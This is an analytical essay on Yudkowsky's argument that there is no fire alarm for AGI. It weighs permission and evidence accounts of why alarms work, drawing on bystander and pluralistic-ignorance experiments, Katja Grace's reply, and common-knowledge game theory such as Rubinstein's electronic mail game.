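# Pluralistic ignorance, common knowledge and the claim that alarms give permission to act

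## The claim that an alarm makes it acceptable to act

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published the fire alarm argument about why people who suspect a danger may do nothing about it. He argued that a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by making it acceptable to leave, and predicted that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The argument draws on a long line of research in social psychology on groups whose members misread one another, and on a distinction in philosophy and game theory between what everyone knows and what everyone knows that everyone knows.

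Yudkowsky was answering the proposal that, because AGI is too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet, the work should start later. The people who proposed this seemed to have in mind some future event after which everybody would agree that the time had come. He asked what effect such an event would need to have on people, and why anyone expected one.

### Smoke, alarms and looking calm

He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended to be unconcerned reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

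On Yudkowsky's reading, nobody in the room wants to look panicky about something that may be nothing. So each student keeps a calm face while glancing at the others to see how they are reacting, and sees only calm faces.

He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of fire, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm. If the strength of the evidence determined what they did, they would respond more readily to the smoke. He concluded that people act on the alarm because it assures them that nobody will lose face by getting up and leaving.

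Yudkowsky also argued that people who see smoke hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. If they hesitated because a fire seemed too unlikely to be worth the bother, he argued, they would feel even more hesitant on hearing an alarm.

According to the permission account, an alarm changes behaviour by making it socially safe to act. The rival evidence account is that an alarm changes behaviour by raising people's estimate of the danger. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, has since defended a view closer to the evidence account.

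Yudkowsky stated the permission account in two ways, sometimes as common knowledge that there is a fire and sometimes as common knowledge that it is fine to react, and his argument depends on the second. The three students could all see the smoke, and could see that the others saw it, so the alarm's advantage cannot just be that everyone notices it together. People also share an understanding of what to do when an alarm sounds, which they lack for smoke, because schools and employers have drilled it into nearly everybody since childhood.

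The smoke room result also has more than one explanation. Yudkowsky gave two standard ones in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. One is that people try to look calm while checking on others, as described above. The other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is that each person may also hope somebody else will take on the burden of acting, and being in a crowd gives them an excuse. Diffusion of responsibility would produce much the same gap between students alone and students in company, but permission to act would not remove it, because someone who is waiting for another person to report the smoke can go on waiting after learning that reporting it is respectable.

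### What people think, and what they think others think

The argument rests on several ideas that are easy to confuse, so one example will illustrate them all. Thirty students sit in a lecture while the lecturer works through a proof. Ana thinks the proof makes no sense to her, which is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. She also thinks the other students follow it, which is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. She thinks this because nobody frowns, and nobody raises a hand when the lecturer asks for questions. Ana keeps her hand down too, because she does not want to be the only slow one.

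Now suppose that 25 of the 30 are as lost as she is and reason just as she does. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, usually because they infer it from public behaviour. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes it as a gap between the actual norm, which is the average of what members really think, and the norm that they perceive. Ana knows that her own calm face hides confusion, but she assumes that everyone else looks calm because they understand. A page from Princeton University describes the same pattern among new students, who pretend to fit in and believe that the other newcomers, who are also pretending, really do.

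After the lecture, a teaching assistant emails each student separately to say that 25 of the 30 were lost. The fact is now mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. Ana doesn't know whether anyone else got the email. She may still keep quiet at the next lecture because, as far as she can tell, the others still think nearly everyone followed and would take her question as a sign that she is slow.

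Suppose instead that the lecturer reads the number out to the whole room. Each student hears it and sees the others hear it, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. If E*p* stands for "everyone knows *p*", mutual knowledge is E*p*, while common knowledge is E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and so on, all together. Nobody works through these steps in their head, but the announcement establishes them all at once. EE*p* matters most for Ana, because she then knows that her question will surprise no one.

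The email and the announcement contain the same number. If more people raise their hands after the announcement than after the email, the difference is due to publicity, not new information about the proof.

### How to measure a misread norm

To detect pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to ask the same people what they think and what they think others think. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller did this in four studies of drinking at Princeton, published in 1993. If the sample represents the student body, the average of the students' ratings of their own comfort with drinking is the comfort of the average student. Their estimates of the average student's comfort should, on average, roughly match that figure if students judge one another's comfort accurately. One student who reports being less comfortable than most may be right, but if the students as a group rate themselves as less comfortable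 than the average student, they have misjudged the norm.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt three of the four studies to test whether language models could stand in for the students, and it describes the original design. In the first study, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. They also marked the range in which they thought half of all students fell. The second study, with 242 participants, added a question about friends. It also varied whether students rated themselves or others first, to guard against a gap that arises only because people rate themselves in contrast to the figure they have just written down. Throughout, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought others were, even when the others were their own friends.

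Schroeder and Prentice (1998) go a little further in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, writing that most students believe their peers are *uniformly* more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. Students therefore misjudge the spread of opinion as well as its average. This matters for anyone thinking of speaking up, because a student who believes that everybody disagrees with her has little reason to look for allies, whereas she could hope to find some if she believed she was in a minority of a third.

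Prentice and Miller also studied how misreading the norm affects people. Over one semester, male students shifted their attitudes towards the norm they wrongly perceived, while female students did not. I think this is the most awkward result for the fire alarm argument, because it means that some people who privately disagree come to hold the view they imagine everyone else holds, so their disagreement may be gone before any alarm sounds. In the last study, 94 students gave their attitudes to a campus ban on beer kegs, and those who felt more out of step with their peers were also less inclined to act on their views and more alienated. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since alienated students may be quicker to feel out of step.

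The method depends on honest answers about oneself. If some students understated their comfort with drinking because moderation seemed more respectable to report to a psychologist, then part of the gap comes from the questionnaire. People also do not always underestimate how many others share their views. In a 1977 experiment that Liu and colleagues also reconstruct, Lee Ross and his colleagues had Stanford undergraduates choose between two courses of action and then estimate how many of their peers would choose the same. People who made a given choice thought it more common than did people who rejected it, an error called the false consensus effect. The two errors can coexist, since everybody may underestimate how common a view is, with its holders underestimating it less. But nobody can tell without data how a given group will err about a given question.

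### Why no sign of AGI would do

Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but he thought people could dispute every one of them.

Part of his case was historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudged it so badly, others will do worse, because its timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and most of a field is not among them.

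Yudkowsky also thought that people could easily discount achievements in AI, because the first impressive feats a machine achieves tend to be the ones whose difficulty everyone had overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a program can play superb chess using methods that work for little else. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its techniques looked more general. Even so, anyone could argue in public that Go was just easier than people had thought, and he admitted he could not say how many years' warning AlphaGo gave.

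He noted that leading researchers had more or less published their own criteria for alarm. They would believe that AGI was near when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine struck them as really intelligent in conversation. He thought that the first would come too late to help, and that the second would hardly come at all, because laboratories pay people at the frontier to do things that are still hard. He equated the third with AGI having already arrived. Plenty of people now find chatbots such as ChatGPT intelligent to talk to, yet people still dispute how near AGI is, which fits his broader prediction but not his view that the third criterion would mean AGI had arrived.

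He concluded that nothing short of a running AGI would serve as a fire alarm. Until then, there would be no moment when people could see that everyone agreed and act without fear of seeming frightened or silly. He acknowledged that the future might surprise him.

The last step seems to me to need more support than the fact that the signs are arguable. By Yudkowsky's own account, alarms in buildings work even though they are poor evidence of fire. A sign of AGI could presumably be just as poor and still get people to act, if they had agreed beforehand what to do when it appeared. So his conclusion also requires that nobody will manage to set up such an agreement. He touched on this when he wrote that nobody had given a serious account of what the alarm would be, and that if somebody did, the next person to try would name something different. That is plausible as a description of 2017, but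 it is a rather thin reason to think that such an agreement can never be set up.

### The thought experiment, and the two claims inside the argument

Near the end, Yudkowsky offered readers a way to check their own motives. A reader might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. Yudkowsky asked that reader to imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts the chance at 50%, and that everyone agrees on the right policy for a world with that probability. The reader's own estimate hasn't changed, so if acting on the policy now feels very different, the reader's nervousness was not about when AGI would arrive.

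The test is good because it holds the first-order belief fixed and changes what other people think. But if everyone endorses the policy, presumably many of them will also carry it out, and some policies achieve little unless many people do. A researcher who would gladly slow her work down alongside all her rivals, but sees no point in doing it alone, will feel the difference Yudkowsky describes without any fear of embarrassment. The test also relies on people's reading of their own feelings, which he had argued a few pages earlier they get wrong in exactly this kind of case.

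Apart from the forecast that no alarm will come, the argument contains two claims about people. The first is that many AI researchers, officials and members of the public are worried about AI but keep quiet because they wrongly think few others share the worry. Establishing this would require asking them Prentice and Miller's two questions, about their own view and their estimate of other people's. Surveys showing a high level of concern among AI researchers would not be enough. Silence would not be enough either, because people who say nothing may simply be unworried, in which case what looks like pluralistic ignorance is ordinary disagreement.

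The other claim is that a public event would free people to act on their hidden worry by making it common knowledge. This could be false even if the worry exists. Perhaps a private correction, like the email to Ana, works just as well, in which case people need only accurate second-order beliefs, not common knowledge. Or perhaps neither the email nor the announcement leads anyone to act, because people kept quiet to protect their salaries or because they could think of nothing useful to do.

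Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this second point. Under his "law of continued failure", an institution that is failing badly now will not suddenly act well after the next shock, because an institution able to learn from the shock would mostly have avoided the failure. If he is right, a real alarm might make it acceptable for many people to act on AI, but they would still act badly.

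## Whether an alarm can work without adding evidence

An alarm could get people out of a building in any of four ways. It can raise a listener's estimate of the danger, which is enough for the evidence account to explain why she leaves. It can change what she thinks the others believe, for instance by suggesting that they now suspect a fire too. It can create common knowledge, since a siren is public. And it can oblige her to leave, if a school, employer or fire brigade has made a rule about alarms and perhaps drilled her in following it.

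The permission account relies on beliefs about others and on common knowledge. Obligation doesn't fit well with either this account or the evidential one. A student who leaves her dormitory because the university police will otherwise make her leave need not believe anything about the fire or about what her neighbours think of her.

### A rule for when to leave

Suppose that a person leaves the room if

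*pL* > *c* + *s*(1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss she avoids by leaving if it is, *c* is the bother of leaving, *s* is the embarrassment she suffers if the others disapprove, and *q* is the chance that they approve. She compares the loss she expects to avoid with the bother and embarrassment she expects from leaving. Dividing both sides by *L* gives how probable the danger must be before she will leave.

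With the invented values *L* = 100, *c* = 5 and *s* = 60, suppose she thinks the chance that the others would approve, *q*, is only 0.2. Her expected embarrassment is 60 × 0.8 = 48. Adding *c* gives 53, so she leaves only if *p* is above 0.53. If an alarm raises *q* to 0.95, her expected embarrassment drops to 3 and the total to 8, so she leaves if *p* is above 0.08. If she puts the chance of fire at 0.3, she would therefore stay before the alarm and leave after it, despite having learned nothing new about the fire. So it is at least logically possible for an alarm to work without adding evidence.

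But permission only changes how probable a fire must be before she will leave. Even if everyone is certain to approve, leaving is worth the bother only if *p* is above 0.05, so someone who puts the chance of fire at 2% will stay in her seat. Likewise, an official who thinks the danger from AI is negligible won't act on it, however much permission he has.

An obligation to leave can make a person go even if she is sure that there is no fire. Suppose that staying brings a penalty of 10, such as a row with the police. When *q* is 0.95, that penalty alone is more than the total loss of 8 from leaving now.

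The rule contains a second-order belief, *q*, but no separate term for common knowledge. A private assurance that raised *q* to 0.95 would work as well as a siren. Common knowledge matters when the others' approval depends on what they think she has seen. Grace (2021) gives an example in *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky. If you think there is a 5% risk of fire, but your friends might think you are fleeing a 0.01% risk, you may be less keen to leave than if you all had common knowledge of a 1% risk. Grace accepts that this makes sense in theory but doubts that it describes real alarms, because people have no idea what probability of fire an alarm indicates.

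### People who ignore alarms

Grace tentatively agrees that people hide their caution when others are watching. She disputes that alarms fix this, and her clearest evidence is that people often ignore alarms.

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment that added a smoke alarm. A person alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stay where they are. Dominic Abrams, the professor who appears in the film, told her that the participants were genuine but that the researchers never wrote up the experiment. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do. Grace also collected a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms in places including an airport and a hospital. She cites the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals, but she isn't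 sure how well that explains the deaths.

The tweets are weak evidence, since few people would tweet about an alarm that everyone obeyed. One reader also noted that some of the tweets may describe drills. People also ignore alarms for reasons other than embarrassment. In *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate*, an article for building managers, Jelenewicz says that occupants of public buildings may not hear or recognise the signal, or may not know how to respond, and that nuisance alarms make the system less credible.

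A controlled experiment gives Grace better support. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while people matched pairs of images on a screen. They tested 75 people in a real room and another 75 in a virtual copy. In the real room, 25 people were alone, 25 stood beside an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task, and 25 stood beside an actor who walked out. The reported odds correspond to 17 people leaving when alone, 3 with the passive actor and 23 with the active one.

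One companion, an actor who seemed unconcerned, was enough to keep 22 of 25 people in a room while a fire alarm sounded. Yudkowsky had written that an alarm promises people "with certainty" that they won't be embarrassed if they leave. He could reply that the actor removed this assurance by openly ignoring the alarm. That is fair, but it means the assurance lasts only until someone visibly ignores the alarm, which people often do. His account also has trouble explaining why eight people stayed when they were alone, since nobody was there to think them foolish.

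The evidence account also has trouble explaining the experiment. If the passive actor had kept people in the room by persuading them that there was no fire, those people should have rated the risk lower than participants in the other two conditions did. Ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions and did not help predict who left. However, the difference between conditions was fairly close to statistical significance, and people gave their ratings afterwards, when they may have wanted to justify what they had done.

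Grace adds a logical objection. If people know that alarms sometimes fail to make leaving respectable, then nobody who hears one can be sure that the others now find leaving respectable, let alone that the others are sure of it. She is right about common knowledge in the strict sense, but the decision rule requires only that *q* be high, and an alarm that makes approval 95% likely is nearly as effective as one that makes it certain. Her objection therefore weakens the claim about common knowledge more than the claim about permission.

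### How groups act without an alarm

Grace also thinks that groups rarely need an alarm, because they usually become concerned gradually. Someone asks noncommittally whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and somebody gets up to look. Each of them shows a little more worry if the others received the last remark well, and eventually the group is either alarmed or reassured. If one person walks out, she stakes her reputation on there being a fire, which makes it less embarrassing for the next person to follow.

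She expects much the same with large risks. The nearest thing to an alarm she found for ozone depletion was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which supported the hypothesis that it was happening and seems to have led to national bans on CFCs, the chemicals responsible. But presumably some people were already worried, or nobody would have investigated. With recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, concern spread from a few scientists until it led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, and other scientists opposed it to the end. During the Covid pandemic, people took widely varying precautions and never came close to agreement. The bombing of Hiroshima was a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but it was unclear what the equivalent of evacuating would have been.

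The decision rule fits this gradual picture quite well because it does not require a single major event. With the numbers above, each increase of 0.1 in *q* lowers the required probability by 0.06, so a candid colleague or a new survey could each let a few more people act.

It also leads Grace to different advice from Yudkowsky, who wanted people to act now because no alarm would ever come. She thinks someone unconvinced about AGI should not act for that reason, but should keep reading the evidence while correcting for a bias towards looking relaxed. She argues that if most people believed the world was flat, the lack of any event that would make it respectable to believe in a round world would be a poor reason to start believing in one.

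One reader of her essay replied that she had proved the wrong thing. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky would probably agree that most risks come without an alarm, and that the problem is that nobody sets up a mechanism for creating common knowledge in those cases. The reader saw remarkably little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a risk without such a mechanism, and cited Covid, the *Challenger* disaster, Chernobyl and global warming as evidence that they don't.

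This is a good challenge, and Grace's cases don't fully answer it. The ozone case depended on a report from a national academy, which anyone could read and cite, and the recombinant DNA case led to a conference where scientists met face to face. The report and the conference could each plausibly have created common knowledge, even if only among the people who mattered. Her cases do show that concern can grow for some time before such an event, and that the worried people can bring the event about themselves.

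The reader's counterexamples are no stronger. A disaster shows that people failed to prevent it, but not that they failed because they lacked common knowledge. Practically everyone knew about the pandemic and knew that everyone else knew, yet governments and citizens still disagreed about what to do. Both sides also chose their own examples. A fair test would start from a list of risks that somebody drew up before knowing how each turned out.

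### Whether people are afraid of looking scared

Grace points out that even in the smoke room, fear of looking scared is only one possible explanation. Groups may instead judge better than individuals, because three people who all find the smoke doubtful have more to go on than one person does. There was in fact no fire, so perhaps people are too jumpy when they are alone and being in a group corrects this. But the fact that the groups were right is only weak evidence of better judgment, because experimenters don't set real fires.

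An earlier experiment by Darley and Latané is a bigger problem for the claim that alarms give permission to act. People heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who believed that four others could hear it too were less likely to help than those who believed they were the only ones, even though the others could not see how they responded. Diffusion of responsibility explains this well, but embarrassment in front of an audience does not.

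Grace also lists things she would find hard to do in company for what feels like the same reason, such as wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation, or getting up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. None of these would make her look frightened. People may dislike looking odd in any way, or making a scene. Or walking out may be a bid for the others to follow, which is painful if nobody does. Grace imagines someone explaining that they are going outside because they are unreasonably cautious. If people are afraid of looking scared, saying this should make leaving harder, but if they are afraid of seeming to claim authority over the group, it should make leaving easier. Grace's intuition is that it makes leaving easier.

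The permission account can accommodate much of this, since *s* in the rule could stand for any kind of social discomfort. But what counts as permission would then depend on the kind of discomfort. Someone who is afraid of making a bid for leadership needs another person to go first, and learning that fear of AI has become respectable won't help her much.

Outside the laboratory, many people advertise their fears because their political or social group applauds them for it. Grace suggests that once a worry has a following, expressing it mostly shows which side a person is on, and some people face pressure to sound more worried than they are. She still guesses that there is somewhat more pressure to hide fear than to show it.

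### What else an alarm might do

Grace thinks alarms work in several ways, which may include giving the kind of permission Yudkowsky described. She guesses that they mostly alert people who haven't noticed the fire, especially people who are asleep. *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response* (2023), a chapter in a book on residential fire safety, reports that after smoke alarms were installed outside the bedrooms of 17,000 mobile homes, about as many fires broke out as the statistics had predicted, but the records show no deaths. A sleeping family has no onlookers to worry about, so the alarms presumably worked by telling people about the fire. But the example doesn't show how alarms affect people who can already see smoke, whose behavior was what puzzled Yudkowsky.

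An alarm may also give people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Grace suspects that people often think her foolish when she gets up because she smells smoke, whereas she would seem reasonable if she looked around after an alarm. She thinks someone worried about AI likewise does better to point to an impressive system or a survey of researchers than to say that AI seems scary. This kind of evidence also gives people permission to act, so it belongs partly to both accounts. But it doesn't require common knowledge, and it can help one person a little without freeing everybody at once.

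Another possibility is that the alarm gives people a reason to leave that is unrelated to fear. Other such reasons would be a frail mother who insists on going outside, or free beer in the car park. The alarm's noise is one because even someone certain that there is no fire will want to get away from it.

Grace gives more weight to authority. She has mostly seen people obey alarms in schools and dormitories, where anyone who stays will have to deal with the people in charge. In the film, the people waiting for instructions responded very quickly when somebody in a vest told them to go. A columnist in the NFPA Journal (2017), a fire protection magazine, describes a similar case at an airport where porters heard alarms so often that they ignored them unless a radio call confirmed the emergency. The radio call carried authority, but it was also better evidence than the alarm, so the story fits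 either explanation.

Authorities can be cautious without embarrassment because they write their rules long before a fire, when a strict rule doesn't make its author look frightened. An individual can also commit in advance, by saying that she isn't too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. Neither the rule nor the commitment makes the alarm more accurate. Grace compares such an alarm to a university that occasionally orders all its researchers to stop what they're doing and work on AI risk, though it knows no more about the danger than anyone else.

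People may also leave when an alarm rings because that is what cooperative people do, though something has to establish that norm. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay attributed it to school drills and suggested that people could choose a fairly arbitrary advance in AI and train themselves to respond to it.

Even fire training has limits. Proulx and Reid (2006), in *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire*, surveyed people who had been in the building during a 2003 fire that killed six. Of the respondents, 85% had received fire safety training, but only 20% understood the evacuation procedure. The training may still have helped, since the survey doesn't show how they would have fared without it. With AI, nobody agrees on what to rehearse, which is a further problem. As Grace notes, most problems allow many levels of caution, and an event that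 makes it respectable to take a look may leave someone who wants to jump out of the window as embarrassed as before.

The reader's suggestion does agree with Grace's point, near the end of her essay, that people build fire alarms. She proposes choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and getting authorities to endorse both the benchmarks and the precautions that should follow. Yudkowsky assumes in his forecast that nobody will manage this kind of prior agreement.

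### Other people's calm as evidence

A deeper difficulty in comparing the two accounts is that other people's reactions are evidence about the danger. An event that changes what people dare to do will therefore usually also change what they believe.

Suppose a woman sees smoke and puts the chance of fire at 20%. She thinks a companion would look calm 40% of the time if there were a fire and 90% of the time if there were not. By Bayes' rule, one calm companion lowers her estimate to 10%, and a second, if he judges independently, lowers it to about 4.7%. Under the earlier assumptions, leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of fire is at least 5%. She would therefore leave if she were alone but stay with two calm companions, even though embarrassment plays no part in her decision.

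Her reasoning goes wrong if her companions are hiding their worry, because they would then look calm whether or not there was a fire, and she could infer almost nothing from their calm. This is pluralistic ignorance again, but here it lowers her first-order estimate of the danger, so telling her that it is fine to leave would not help. She would need to learn that the others are worried, and their worry is evidence of danger.

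Latané and Darley favoured an explanation close to this one. Participants who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two, from different groups, suggested it was a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. If the participants were right about their own thinking, being with other people had changed their estimate of the danger. But they also said they had paid little attention to the others, which is hard to reconcile with how much the others affected them. And if Yudkowsky is right that people mistake embarrassment for doubt, the participants' accounts of their reasons can't settle whether their estimate had changed.

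The same thing happens in reverse when people start to leave. The first person to get up shows the rest that someone takes the danger seriously and makes it less awkward to follow, so *p* and *q* rise together. Even an alarm that at first only gave people permission to leave would produce evidence once someone left.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

One way to distinguish the evidence account from the permission account is to vary how reliable an alarm is and tell people its reliability. On the evidence account, an alarm that has been right half the time should clear a room much better than one that has been right one time in ten. On the permission account, with the numbers used above, both should be reliable enough to clear the room, because people who expect approval need a probability of only 0.08 to leave.

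An experimenter could also control who sees whom. If a participant can watch the others but knows they can't see her, their calm can still persuade her that there is no fire, and she has no reason to be embarrassed about leaving. If they can see her but she can't see them, she may be embarrassed, but she can't take their calm as a sign that she is safe. Comparing how many people stay seated in each arrangement would show which effect is stronger. It would also help to ask participants for a private estimate of the danger before anyone moves, since Kinateder and Warren asked only afterwards.

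Drills offer a way to test whether people respond to alarms out of obligation. In both drills and nuisance alarms, the siren sounds when nothing is burning, so each should make the next alarm less convincing as evidence of a fire. But in a drill, everyone leaves and sees everyone else leave. If people who have been through many drills respond better than people who have heard equally many nuisance alarms, then habit, rules or shared expectations must be making up for the lost credibility.

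For AI, the nearest equivalent is to ask the same researchers or officials Prentice and Miller's two questions, in confidence, before and after a prominent event. If more of them speak out while their own estimates of the danger stay the same, that favours the permission account. If their estimates rise before they speak out, that favours the evidence account. The timing matters because a researcher who answers a month after the event may have changed her mind because of what her colleagues said in the meantime.

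## Theory: what common knowledge adds when people must act together

The rule for leaving a room depended on what other people would think of a person who left, but not on whether they would leave too. Yet many things a worried person might do about AI achieve little, or leave her much worse off, unless others do them as well. In such cases, game theory gives a reason other than embarrassment to care about common knowledge.

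### When speaking up pays only in company

Suppose Maya and Tom work at the same AI company, and each is deciding whether to object to a product launch at tomorrow's meeting. If both object, the managers will probably listen. If only one does, the launch will go ahead and the objector will be seen as a troublemaker. In the table, which uses invented values, the first number in each cell is Maya's payoff and the second is Tom's.

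| | Tom speaks | Tom stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya speaks** | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| **Maya stays silent** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, in which acting is worthwhile only if enough others act too. If Maya thinks the chance that Tom will speak is *r*, then speaking is worth 4*r* − 6(1 − *r*) to her on average, while silence is worth 0, so she should speak if *r* is above 0.6. More generally, if she gains *g* when they both speak and loses *l* when she speaks alone, she should speak if *r* is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). Evidence of danger still matters, because a more worried Maya has more to gain from stopping the launch. If *g* rose from 4 to 14, the threshold would fall to 0.3.

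The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither person would want to change their own choice if the other person kept theirs. In one they both speak, and in the other they both stay silent, although both would prefer that they both speak.

Maya may learn that Tom is worried and still not know whether he will speak. He will speak only if he is more than 60% confident that she will too, so she has to consider what he thinks she will do, and therefore what he thinks she thinks about him. Even if their worry became common knowledge, each could still expect the other to say nothing, so silence would remain an equilibrium. To speak, they also need to expect each other to act on the worry.

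### How people settle on the same action

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people come to expect the same thing of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) quotes his 1960 example of a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no plan for where to meet. He can't just predict where she will go, because she is trying to predict where he will go. Schelling thought they would probably find each other by picking a place so obvious that each was sure it was obvious to both. He called such solutions focal points.

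The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969). On his account, people follow a convention when they all do their part in one equilibrium because they have common knowledge that they all intend to. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, repeats an example of Lewis's that fits the fire alarm argument. One friend tells another about two people who lost each other in the subway and happened to meet again at Charles Street. The next day the friends also lose each other in the subway, and each may decide to wait there. Lewis noted that the story doesn't need to be true, and neither friend needs to believe it. People could likewise use an AI system's score on some test to decide when to act, even if they all thought it a poor measure of danger, provided that each expected the others to respond to it.

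But they would also have to agree on what to do. Chwe mentions that many Ghanaians would like an indigenous national language but disagree about which it should be. People worried about AI have a similar problem if half want a pause and half want licensing.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann gave a definition of common knowledge that avoids the endless list of who knows what. Morris (1999) states it formally in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. Each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups. She knows which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within a group apart. An event is public if everyone knows it has happened whenever it happens. A fact *E* is common knowledge in the true state ω if there is a public event *F* such that ω ∈ *F* ⊆ *E*, which means that *F* has happened and that *E* is true whenever *F* happens. The lecturer's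 reading out of the number of confused students was a public event, because it could not happen without everyone in the room noticing.

A public statement can change what people do even if they all already know it is true. In a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own. Suppose two diners are messy. Each can see the other, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face had been clean, the other would have seen no messy faces, concluded that she herself was the messy one, and wiped her face. So both wipe their faces at the second ring. Before the announcement, neither could learn anything from the other's failure to move.

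### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that people can seem to come very close to common knowledge and still fail to coordinate. With small changes, his game fits Maya and Tom. Suppose only Maya sees the results of a safety test. With probability 0.51 the test is clean, and anyone who objects to the launch loses 6 whatever the other does. With probability 0.49 the test is bad, and the payoffs are those in the table. Both probabilities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

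If the test is bad, Maya's computer automatically emails Tom's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. On average the computers send 100 messages, including the lost one. Maya and Tom each see how many messages their own computer sent and then decide whether to speak.

1. If the test is clean, Maya stays silent.
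2. If Tom gets no message, either the test was clean (probability 0.51) or it was bad and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The first is about 99% likely, so Tom stays silent.
3. If Maya's computer sends one message and gets no confirmation, either her message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Tom's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). There is thus a 50.25% chance that her message got lost, in which case Tom is silent, by step 2. The chance that he speaks is at most 49.75%, and she needs 60%, so she stays silent.
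4. If Tom's computer sends one confirmation and hears nothing more, it is again slightly more likely that his own message got lost than that the reply did. If his got lost, Maya is silent, by step 3, so he stays silent too.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. After a hundred messages, both know that the test was bad, both know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet neither speaks. In Aumann's terms, however long the exchange was, one of the two can't distinguish it from an exchange one message shorter. This links even the longest exchange, step by step, to the case where the test was clean and the computers sent nothing.

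The argument depends on the payoffs. If speaking together were worth 9 instead of 4, Maya would need a confidence of only 40%, and the 49.75% in step 3 could be enough. The confirmations also make it harder to act together. If the system sent one message and no confirmations, Maya would be 99% sure that Tom had received it, and Tom, if he received it, would be certain that she had seen the test, so both could plan to speak. When Maya expects a confirmation and none arrives, she doubts that Tom knows, and Tom has to allow for her doubt.

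In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A company whose staff talk about their worries within teams, but never all together, is closer to that case than to the exchange between two computers.

### How people manage with less

Few people would stay silent after a hundred confirmations. Chwe raises the objection that hardly anyone can think through more than two or three layers of "I know that she knows". If coordination required infinitely many layers, nobody would coordinate.

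One reply is that people recognise situations that produce common knowledge without working through the layers. Two people who make eye contact both know that they are doing so, and they know from experience that this is enough for common knowledge. Chwe gives an example of someone misreading such a situation. At a research laboratory with a video link between offices, a psychologist and a male colleague were both changing for jujitsu. He covered his camera, and because she could no longer see him, she assumed that he could no longer see her. She had treated the video link as if it worked like meeting face to face, rather than miscounting layers of knowledge.

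This explains how people with ordinary minds could have common knowledge, but not whether they need it. The more important reply is that an approximation is enough. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaced knowledge with sufficiently confident belief. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines a fact as common *p*-belief, for a confidence level *p* such as 0.9, if everyone is at least that confident of it, everyone is at least that confident that everyone is, and so on without end. When *p* is close to 1, the outcomes are similar to those under common knowledge.

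Suppose the company emails the bad test result separately to Maya and Tom, each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and both know how the system works. If Maya gets her email, she is 99% sure that Tom got his, and the same is true for Tom if he gets his. When both emails arrive, that fact is common 0.99-belief but not common knowledge. Since 99% is well above 60%, each can plan to speak on receiving the email and expect the other to do the same. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players. The players can coordinate with at most mutual knowledge, provided messages fail rarely enough.

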